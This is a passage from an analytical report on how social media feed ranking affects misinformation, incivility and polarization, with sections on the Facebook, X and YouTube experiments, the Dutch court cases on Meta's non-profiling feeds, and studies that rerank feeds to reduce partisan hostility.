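| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

The share of untrustworthy posts rose 68.8% from a small base of 2.6%, an increase of about 18 posts per thousand. Uncivil posts fell by about 14 per thousand. People also spent less time on Facebook. If they saw 20% fewer posts overall, they saw about 35% more untrustworthy posts in total and 54% fewer uncivil ones.

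Switching to a chronological feed made the feed less trustworthy but more polite. This may be because the switch removed both Facebook's demotions and quality terms, which were aimed at misinformation, and its engagement weights, which rewarded the comments that insults attract. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it changed everything at once, and people on the chronological feed also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

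Guess and colleagues found that three months of chronological feeds had no significant effect on affective polarization, disagreement over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, said they didn't know why. They suggested that three months might be too short, that the platforms had already been around for a long time, or that people get information from many other places.

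A parallel experiment kept Facebook's ranking but removed reshared posts. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, removing reshares cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, whereas the chronological feed increased it. It also cut political news by more than half and left people knowing less about the news, because reshares carry more content from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Political attitudes didn't measurably change in this experiment either.

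### Was Facebook's ranked feed unusually clean that autumn?

Facebook introduced emergency election measures partway through the experiment, so the ranked feed wasn't its normal one throughout. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 such changes, which Guess and colleagues hadn't reported, and use a separate dataset from Meta to examine views of news from more than a thousand outlets over about a year. The share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was around 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021.

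Guess and colleagues found 68.8% more untrustworthy content on the chronological feed than on the ranked one, which is equivalent to 40.9% less on the ranked feed. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures could account for much of the difference. Without that caveat, readers might conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation just as much.

A rough calculation shows how much the measures could have affected the comparison. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59.1. If the measures reduced the ranked share by 24% for the whole experiment and had no effect on the chronological feed, the ranked share without them would have been 59.1/0.76, or about 78. The chronological feed would then have 29% more untrustworthy content than the ranked one, not 69%. But the drop began on 3 November,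 so it covered only 51 of the 91 days. With that adjustment, the ranked share without the measures would be about 68 and the difference about 46%.

Under either assumption, the chronological feed is still worse, but by much less. The calculation also mixes two definitions. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted any post from a source with at least two misinformation reports. The 24% could be too high, because some of it might have nothing to do with the measures, or too low, because a surge of election falsehoods at the time might have hidden part of their effect.

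In the original paper, Guess and colleagues acknowledged in general terms that the results might have been different if they had compared the chronological feed with another ranking system. The caveat is fair, but readers couldn't learn from it that the ranking system changed during the study. Bagchi and colleagues point out that academics had to register their plans in advance, while platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms and could in principle improve them while researchers are watching.

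The criticism applies less to the finding on political attitudes. Reducing untrustworthy content in the ranked feed would make the two feeds more alike in that respect, and so make an effect harder to detect, but what people saw still differed considerably between the feeds.

### Switching the algorithm on and off at X

Facebook and Instagram had been ranking feeds for years by 2020, so the election study could only test turning ranking off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested turning it on as well as off. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers, who worked without X's cooperation, randomly assigned participants to one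 of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 85% said they used their assigned feed most or all of the time.

Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. They were also 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and affective polarization didn't change.

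Switching the ranked feed off had no comparable effect. On the same index, people who left the ranked feed differed from those who stayed by 0.017 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 3,760 participants had started on the ranked feed, compared with about 1,200 on the chronological one, so the study would almost certainly have detected a reversal as large as the original shift.

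Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow help explain the difference. They collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. The ranked feed had 58% fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed and 27% more from political activists. It also had about 20% more conservative posts and about 3% more liberal ones. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed because it shows posts from the accounts a user follows.

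Suppose Dana switches to the ranked feed in July, sees a conservative activist's posts and follows him. When she switches back to the chronological feed in September, she still sees his posts because she follows him. Her neighbour, who found the same activist on the ranked feed in 2021, also keeps seeing his posts after switching to the chronological feed for the experiment. In both cases, the earlier ranking still affects what they see.

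The data fit this explanation. After the experiment, people who had switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off showed no significant change in the kinds of accounts they followed.

But the evidence on followed accounts is more limited than that on opinions, because it covers only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. The two switches also involved different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older, more often had a college education and used X more for hard news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but the researchers can't rule out that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, made people both choose the chronological feed and respond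 differently to a ranked one.

The political direction of the effects may be specific to X. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. Elon Musk had owned the company for over six months by the time of the study, and Gauthier and colleagues say such effects depend partly on the owner's preferences. But Musk can't be the whole explanation, because they also cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016.

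The asymmetry weakens one common reading of the election study. If people keep following the accounts that ranking led them to, turning ranking off for three months could leave their opinions unchanged even if ranking had influenced them earlier. This doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm ever influenced their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook became less polarized. Losing contact with the accounts they followed could explain that result. But they also lost everything else on Facebook, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of those accounts.

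### What a switch for one user can't show

The comparison is also weaker evidence about engagement than it seems, because a platform's ranked feed includes quality terms as well. Suppose that 4% of the posts in a chronological feed are junk, that ranking by engagement alone would raise this to 5%, and that adding quality terms would cut it to 2.5%. A test comparing the full ranked feed with the chronological one would show junk falling from 4% to 2.5%, even though the engagement weights increase it. Cunningham and colleagues warn against inferring the relationship between engagement and quality from such comparisons, and note that the ranked feeds in both the Twitter holdout and the election study included quality measures.

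To separate the two, a platform would need a third group of users, with engagement weights set to zero and the quality terms still on. Long-running holdouts at some companies partly do this. Cunningham and colleagues say the "chronological" feeds in these holdouts usually keep some quality filters and rules for variety.

The result also depends on which posts go into the feed. Ravi Iyer, who worked on reducing harm at Facebook for more than four years, and Berkeley professor Juliana Schroeder make this point in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's* (2023). Facebook collects posts from groups and pages, as well as friends' comments, on the assumption that ranking will sort them out. Showing all of it in chronological order puts no limit on what Iyer and Schroeder call "hyper-active attention seekers". They expect a chronological feed containing only friends'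 original posts would perform very differently.

Suppose you follow 50 friends who each post once a day and 2 pages that each post 50 times. If the posts arrive evenly through the day and you read the newest 30, about 20 will come from the two pages. If the pages double their output, that rises to 24, and your friends get 6 places instead of 10. A chronological feed therefore creates its own incentive to post often, and anyone with enough material can benefit. This conclusion comes from reasoning rather than measurement, and none of the four tests shows how much more publishers would post.

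The tests changed only individual users' feeds, so publishers had no reason to adapt. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* points out the same limit in the election study. If every user got a chronological feed, publishers might improve it by no longer writing posts to attract comments. They might also start posting ten times a day, which would make the feed worse.

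Participants' friends also kept their ranked feeds and went on sharing what they found there, so participants could still see posts that Facebook's ranking had selected for their friends. Iyer's primer lists this among the researchers' explanations for why attitudes didn't change.

Even for a single user, changing the main feed leaves much of the platform unchanged. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) used a browser extension to give X users one week each of the chronological and algorithmic timelines, in random order. In the study's observation week, the average participant saw over a thousand tweets, more than half of them outside the timeline, where a switch to chronological order would have no direct effect.

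### The European right to a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what each user wants. A chronological feed meets this requirement, but other kinds may too. A feed that showed everyone the country's most-commented posts would use no personal profile but would still reward engagement. The law therefore lets users opt out of personalized ranking, but not necessarily out of ranking for engagement.

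Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological option but didn't display it prominently, and the apps went back to the profiled feed after the user closed them, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In April 2025, Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and other European organizations complained to the Irish regulator. After Meta refused its demands, Bits of Freedom also sued in Amsterdam.

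On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom. The court found that the automatic return to the profiled feed was an illegal "dark pattern", a design that steers users away from their own choices (CADE, *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*). Moving to another section of the app had also triggered the return. The court gave Meta two weeks to provide "direct and easily available" access to the non-profiled feed (AFP, *Meta must ease access to non-profiled timeline*, 2025). Meta said it couldn't make the changes that fast, and the appeal court granted it a limited postponement (Bits of Freedom, 2025).

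Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* announced that Dutch users have been able to switch to an unprofiled feed and stay on it since 1 January 2026. Later that month, NL Times' *Meta drops appeal against court ruling requiring non-algorithmic social media timelines* (2026) reported that Meta had dropped its appeal, but it had dropped only part of it. According to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*, an account from the campaigners' side, Meta withdrew its objections on the substance one working day before the hearing but still disputed whether the case was urgent and whether the deadline had been fair.

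The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided those points on 10 March 2026 in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*. It again sided with the campaigners, and raised the maximum penalty for failing to comply from €5 million to €10 million, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*. Because Meta had dropped its main objections, the court didn't test the claim that resetting a user's choice breaks the law. The relief is also provisional, since these were summary proceedings, and the order covers only the Netherlands. Even so, DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) describes the October ruling as the first of its kind and a case study in how private groups can enforce the Act.

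A lasting option matters only if people choose it. Cunningham and colleagues found that people often make little use of platforms' ranking controls. The 24% of participants who already used X's chronological feed in 2023 are an encouraging exception, but they were active users from a paid survey panel and had deliberately rejected the default. The share may be lower on Facebook or Instagram, where many people have never thought about how the feed works. People who switch will also still follow the accounts they found through ranking, so a feed without profiling may change less for someone who has used Instagram for ten years than for a new user.

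## YouTube's watch time, satisfaction surveys and user controls

YouTube has kept its personalized recommendations but has more than once changed the measures it uses to rank videos. It first ranked them largely by clicks, added watch time in 2012, and later added viewers' survey answers. It also demotes some kinds of video and gives viewers buttons for rejecting recommendations.

### From clicks to minutes

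In YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building the recommender, explains the first change. By 2011, staff had learned that people often clicked on videos they didn't then watch. In his example, a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest it has them, but finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The next video is the same, and the fan keeps clicking until they find the real footage. If the objective is clicks, each of those misleading videos counts as a success.

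When YouTube added watch time to its ranking, views immediately fell by 20%. Some drop would be expected if the change worked, because viewers who find the video they want first have no reason to open others looking for it. But a team that judged launches by views alone would have rejected the change.

The evidence for a long-term gain is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite Goodrow's post for the claim that YouTube reported a long-term increase in retention, meaning that people kept coming back. But the post gives no retention figure. Goodrow writes only that YouTube thought it more important to give viewers more value. The gain is still plausible, because staff from several platforms told the workshop that longer engagements tend to be worth more for retention than brief ones.

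Watch time also has a weakness of its own, which Goodrow illustrates with his own habits. He has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. YouTube's answer was "valued watchtime", which counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five. These invented numbers show how the three measures differ:

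| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Expected minutes | Chance of 4–5 stars | Expected valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan talk with a misleading title | 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10% | 0.002 |
| Late-night compilation | 8% | 15 | 1.20 | 20% | 0.24 |
| Wimbledon highlights | 6% | 8 | 0.48 | 75% | 0.36 |
| Language lesson | 3% | 10 | 0.30 | 85% | 0.255 |

Ranking the videos by clicks puts the misleading one first. Ranking by minutes watched moves it to last but puts the compilation first. Ranking by valued minutes puts the highlights first, with the language lesson narrowly ahead of the compilation.

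YouTube kept the older signals. A YouTube guide lists click-through rate and average view duration alongside likes, dislikes and surveys. But when a video maker asked whether watching half of a five-minute video counts for more than watching three minutes of a ten-minute one, Goodrow replied that it depends on which the viewer is likely to find more satisfying (Tubefilter, 2021).

### How a few ratings become a score for everyone

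YouTube asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars, and then asks why they rated it low or high. Like Facebook, it trains a model on the answers to predict how other viewers would respond, and it keeps some answers out of the training to check the predictions.

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, describe how such predictions enter the ranking. For each of a few hundred candidate videos, the model estimates the chance that a viewer will click, like or dismiss it. It also predicts quantities such as watch time and the viewer's rating. The system combines these predictions by weighted multiplication, with weights that engineers tune by hand.

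Facebook's formula adds its terms instead of multiplying them, which can change the ranking. If one video scores 0.9 for watching and 0.1 for satisfaction, and another scores 0.5 for both, their sums are equal. Their products are 0.09 and 0.25, so with equal weights multiplication favours the second video. Multiplication makes it harder for extra watch time to offset viewers' dislike of a video.

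The paper's best-known result is from a live test on YouTube, in which a new model raised engagement by 0.45% and survey satisfaction by 3.07%. Both the old and new models predicted satisfaction, and the test compared two designs for making several predictions at once. It therefore doesn't show what would happen if YouTube removed the survey predictions. The new model was also larger, and enlarging the old design to the same size raised satisfaction by 1.89%, more than half of the total gain.

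Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, provides a more direct test. It shows viewers a small panel with the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", which they can answer with one tap. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that viewers answer it less than 2% of the time. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so clicks and watch time would outweigh the answers if the model learned from all these signals together.

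Li and colleagues used a separate part of the model for the survey answers. They then adapted a method for training language models on human preferences to train the main ranking to prefer videos that people had called satisfying over those they hadn't. In a seven-day test on 5.1% of traffic, watch time rose by about 0.5% compared with the ordinary ranking. Satisfied answers rose by 0.5–0.9%, and dissatisfied ones fell by 0.7–1.1%.

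Li and colleagues interpret the extra time as lasting value for users, but a week is too short to tell. They also measured satisfaction with the same question they had used to train the model, so it may have got better at pleasing people who answer that question without making viewers happier by any other measure.

### What the ratings leave out

The scarcity of survey responses is a serious problem because the people who answer aren't typical. Kuaishou asks its question only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, which makes sense if you want an informed opinion. But someone who abandons a misleading two-minute video after three seconds is never asked. To detect clickbait, a platform therefore has to combine the survey with watch time, which records the early exit.

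Survey wording affects the results, as it did in Facebook's surveys. Cunningham and colleagues describe a YouTube survey whose options were "not good," "good," "very good," "extremely good," and "absolutely outstanding." These options spread the answers out, but they also change what each point on the scale means. A video that gets four out of five for being "worth your time" might get only "good" on this scale. A rule that counts only the top two answers would then credit the video in the first survey but not in the second, even though the viewer's opinion was the same.

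The predictions are also weak. On one platform, their correlation with actual answers was about 0.2. If viewers were satisfied half of the time and a model sorted videos into a better half and a worse half for each viewer, that correlation would mean they were satisfied with 60% of the better half and 40% of the worse half. This can still be useful across billions of recommendations, but it's a poor guide to what one person will think of one video. The same model can also do better on some subjects, such as cats, than on others, such as politics, and staff thought they might need to collect extra answers where it did badly.

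Several platforms said at the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, though other models were not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this. The commercial case for ranking by predicted satisfaction therefore rests mostly on unpublished company results.

### Demoting tabloid videos

Accurate surveys wouldn't solve every problem either. Arab News reported concerns that YouTube's satisfaction measure could trap people in bubbles of misinformation and like-minded opinion. Goodrow partly agrees, writing that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend them. YouTube demotes such videos.

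The clearest figures come from an earlier demotion, in 2015, when staff noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and lowered their ranking scores. Cunningham and colleagues, citing a 2017 book that quotes Goodrow, report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Goodrow's own post reports a 0.5% increase over two and a half months.

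Both accounts can be true if viewers missed the tabloid videos at first and then found better things to watch. As with Facebook's minimal integrity holdout, a test of only a few weeks would have produced evidence against the demotion.

All the public figures come from one YouTube executive, without a margin of error, and half a percent is a small effect. Because watch time recovered, the case also doesn't show whether YouTube would accept a permanent loss of watch time to make its homepage less sensational.

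### Borderline videos, counted from inside and outside

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos with harmful misinformation, such as those promoting miracle cures. Human evaluators judge whether a video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, with doctors advising on health. Software trained on their judgments then classifies videos across the rest of the site. Evaluators also rate how authoritative news videos are, and YouTube promotes higher-rated videos more, so this rating acts as a quality term in the ranking. The borderline label is used only to demote videos.

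By December 2019, YouTube claimed that US viewers were spending 70% less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. In 2021, Goodrow said consumption of borderline videos from recommendations was "significantly below 1%", with a goal of under 0.5% of all views.

Goodrow also disputes the idea that borderline posts attract more engagement, which Zuckerberg had put forward for Facebook. He argues that people upload far more videos saying the Earth is flat than saying it's round, but that the flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average. This isn't strong evidence, because the average includes every obscure upload and YouTube was already demoting these videos. Few views could mean that people don't want to watch them or that they seldom see them. The tabloid experiment supports his side better because it compared similar groups of viewers.

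In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020), Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid checked the company's claims from outside. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos YouTube suggested watching next. They kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos and used a classifier to estimate how many promoted conspiracy theories. The classifier read titles, transcripts and comments, and in a human check, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial.

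The share of conspiratorial recommendations peaked at almost 10% around the end of 2018 and fell to 3% by early June 2019, a drop of close to 70%. Faddoul and colleagues consider YouTube's figures mostly consistent with theirs. But the share then rose again. When they gave more weight to recommendations shown beside popular videos, which more people see, conspiracy recommendations were only 40% less common at the end of the study than when YouTube announced its changes.

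YouTube's 70% and Faddoul and colleagues' 40% don't necessarily conflict. YouTube measured time spent watching personalized recommendations, while Faddoul and colleagues counted suggestions made to someone who hadn't logged in. If people became less likely to click on the suggestions, or if YouTube cleaned up personalized feeds more thoroughly, watch time would fall further than the number of suggestions. Watch time could also fall less than that for someone with a long history of watching conspiracy videos, which a study of logged-out suggestions can't detect.

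Ten channels that had supplied over 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5%. Five others rose from under 0.5% to 25%. Faddoul and colleagues infer that YouTube was mostly demoting whole channels, so that a channel with a good reputation could publish conspiracy videos and still have them recommended.

That explanation is plausible, but the five include Fox News and the Science Channel, so I would want to see the individual videos before relying on it. Some words that marked a video as conspiratorial, such as "ancient" and "UFO", are also common in television documentaries. The audit probably also missed some conspiracy videos, because it didn't correct for those its classifier failed to flag.

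YouTube also did much better on some subjects than others. Its announcement had given a flat Earth, miracle cures and 9/11 as examples, and the audit found few recommended videos about them. It found none promoting conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus, but videos about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal in the US government, were still common. Faddoul and colleagues conclude that deciding what to demote was "a question of policy more than technology". They don't know why the share rebounded, but suggest that video makers may have found ways around the system, or that YouTube may have relaxed its criteria or replaced manual checks with automatic ones.

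As with Facebook's prevalence figures, a low average can hide heavy exposure among a small group. Cunningham and colleagues mention a change to YouTube's recommender intended to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

Demotion also doesn't remove a channel's other reasons for making such videos. *Conspiracy Brokers* (Ballard, 2022) analyzed 184,218 ads and found that well-known brands appeared about as often on conspiracy channels as on mainstream ones, although YouTube argues that it loses money on borderline content because advertisers avoid it. Ads that were probably predatory or deceptive were almost eleven times as common on the conspiracy channels. Among channels that had lost their YouTube advertising income, 53% linked to other sites where they could make money. Such a channel can keep going with a smaller but loyal audience.

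Outsiders have trouble doing better than these audits. Brookings explains that they must either collect recommendations automatically or ask people to donate their viewing histories. It is hard to reproduce what real people see through automatic collection, and a viewing history doesn't separate what someone wanted to watch from what YouTube showed them.

### Do the rejection buttons work?

The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit linked to the Firefox browser, avoided part of this problem in 2022 by experimenting on real accounts. For its study *Does This Button Work?*, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to five groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one kind of feedback, such as a dislike. In the fifth, it sent nothing, which gave a baseline for how many unwanted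 videos people would get anyway.

Engadget reports the share of unwanted recommendations that each type of feedback prevented:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented | Left out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 89 |

Mozilla called the overall effect small and inadequate. For "not interested" this seems fair, since the name suggests you will stop seeing similar videos. The 43% for blocking a channel is more respectable, because blocking one channel can't stop similar videos from others. Mozilla recommends that YouTube explain this limit next to the button.

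In a survey of 2,757 participants, many said they worked by trial and error, and some logged out or used privacy tools to keep a video from affecting their recommendations. Participants also described watching "guilty pleasures" and clickbait that they didn't want to see more of. Mozilla therefore proposes that YouTube treat user feedback as the most important signal, above watch time.

This would turn the buttons from a personal setting into part of the ranking objective. The reasoning has merit, because a viewer who rejects a video gives YouTube information it can't get from watch time. But the volunteers cared enough about bad recommendations to install an extension, and most viewers don't press the buttons at all. To help those viewers, YouTube would have to predict their rejections from those of the minority who do press them, as Facebook did with its dislike model, and would face the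 same risk that organized groups reject videos for political reasons.

### Settings and defaults

On most platforms in the workshop, at most a few percent of users use ranking controls, apart from choosing whom to follow. Making a control easier to find increased participation as much as tenfold on one platform. Changing the default can have an even larger effect, as Instagram found when it let people hide like counts on posts.

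Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2021 internal Meta document from a Massachusetts court case. When Instagram showed like counts by default, 0.72% of people chose to hide them. When it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden, nearly 50 times as large a share.

Neither number measures how many people wanted hidden likes. The 0.72% leaves out people who wanted them but never found the setting or got round to using it. Young users told Meta that even changing their notification settings felt "overwhelming". The 35% includes people who didn't notice or didn't care. But 65% chose to bring the counts back, so a company that made hidden likes the default couldn't claim to be giving most people what they preferred.

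An internal Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison, such as feeling worse about yourself after seeing other people's posts, by 2%. It had no effect on general measures of well-being. If 100,000 people would otherwise report negative comparison, and hiding likes works equally well for all of them, an optional setting used by 0.72% would spare about 14 people. Hiding likes by default would spare about 700, and hiding them from everyone about 2,000. The estimate of 14 could be too low, because people who seek out the setting may benefit more than average. But even if likes were hidden from everyone, about 98,000 people would still report negative comparison.

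## Ranking by stated preference and by approval across political divides

YouTube and Kuaishou add survey answers to ranking formulas that still reward watching. Academics have used browser extensions to test rankings that depart further from engagement. One team worked out what Twitter users would see if their own survey answers decided the order of posts. Two others built feeds meant to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans, either by moving hostile posts down or by favouring posts that both sides might value.

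### What Twitter users thought of their own feeds

In February 2023, Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which appeared in PNAS Nexus in 2025. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while an overlay hid them so that nobody saw them early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed.

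Participants then rated all the tweets, about 20 each, mixed together in random order. They judged what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side and said whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each party.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
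|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Authors' hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the opposing party | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations means the average tweet in the ranked feed is angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one.

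The last two rows matter most for the choice of objective. People slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall but wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own tests had found that ranking kept people on the site longer, so their behavior didn't match their stated preferences, at least on politics. Some participants may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy partisan fights, which would exaggerate the gap. That reluctance can't easily explain the results for anger and hostility, because using GPT-4 to rate the same tweets gave broadly similar results.

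Readers of the ranked feed felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that companies keep designs that bring people back.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The comparison may also understate the effect of ranking, because earlier rankings had influenced which accounts people followed and what authors learned to write. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a newer study of X, which also found that the feed put engagement first, and that Democrats got more "ragebait" for reasons that remain unclear.

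### Letting people's answers decide the order

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed had less anger, sadness, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's feed, and more happiness.

But almost all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Suppose Priya, a Democrat, has ten tweets in her ranked feed. Three attack Republicans and two attack Democrats. She says she wants to see the first three but not the other two. A feed based on her answers has three hostile tweets instead of five, but all three attack Republicans. In the study, the simulated feed based on readers' answers was no better than Twitter's own at improving how readers felt about the other party.

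Many tweets had the same score, and the simulation had chosen among them at random. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile towards the other side, hostile tweets became much less common, without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side. If Priya said yes to twelve tweets and the feed had room for ten, this rule would drop two of the attacks on Republicans. She wanted those two as well, so the rule adds a goal she never stated, although it doesn't show her anything she rejected.

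The simulated feed could draw on only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform has far more posts to choose from, perhaps including civil ones by Republicans that Priya would welcome. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would keep coming back to it.

### Moving hostile posts down, or up

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the live feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign and reported the results in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, 2025). An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details.

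A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes: hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between parties, distrust of people, unwillingness to mix with the other side, and biased judgments of politicized facts. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. This approach builds on *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), which proposed turning social scientists' measures of such attitudes into goals for ranking.

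After three days with their normal feeds, participants spent seven days in one of two experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, the extension moved hostile posts so far down the feed that people would have to scroll a lot to reach them. In the second, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds.

Before the change, people saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 (10.6%) were hostile. The first experiment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, which would leave one or two a day. The second raised it by 23%, to about 21 a day.

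People whose feeds had fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. Each estimate is imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, but two separate experiments that changed the feed in opposite directions and got opposite results are more convincing than either one alone. When asked inside the feed, people also reported about 5 points less anger, out of 100, with fewer hostile posts and about 5 points more with extra ones. The emotional effects did not appear in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably brief.

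Almost three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience. This makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The effect on engagement is less certain. The 2024 version found no significant change in visits, time, likes or reposts, though most of these measures were lower for people shown fewer hostile posts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, an account of the version in Science, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. A platform should therefore expect a small drop in engagement. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, though both got more than posts about other subjects.

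### Demotion under another name?

By the test this report uses, the first experiment was demotion, which is a form of content moderation. A classifier picked out particular posts and the extension pushed them down, while X ranked everything else as before. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University, citing concerns about censorship.

The cut-off also creates the incentive that Zuckerberg described for borderline posts. The rule moved a post out of sight only if it expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. If X adopted the rule, a campaign's writers could express three hostile attitudes in every post without being ranked lower.

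The same classifier could be part of a new objective. X could subtract a small amount from a post's score for each of the eight attitudes it expresses, so a post with three would lose more reach than one with two, and every political writer would gain some reach by being less hostile. The researchers didn't test this version. Its effect could be larger than the one they measured, or it could be smaller because the most hostile posts would stay in the feed if their predicted engagement was high enough.

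### Five ways to rearrange three platforms

The largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested three winning entries from a competition for new ranking methods and two methods the researchers chose themselves. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 US participants who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. Each method was tested on between 1,300 and 1,450 people. About 2,700 others kept their normal feeds, with the same loading delay as the reranked feeds.

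**Uprank Bridging** scored each post and comment from 0 to 1 for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity, and put those with the highest average first. On average, an item moved by about 15 places in a list of 50. **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** used the formula

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

where "persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping, and a combined measure of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. "Toxicity" covers insults, threats, attacks on identity and general toxicity.

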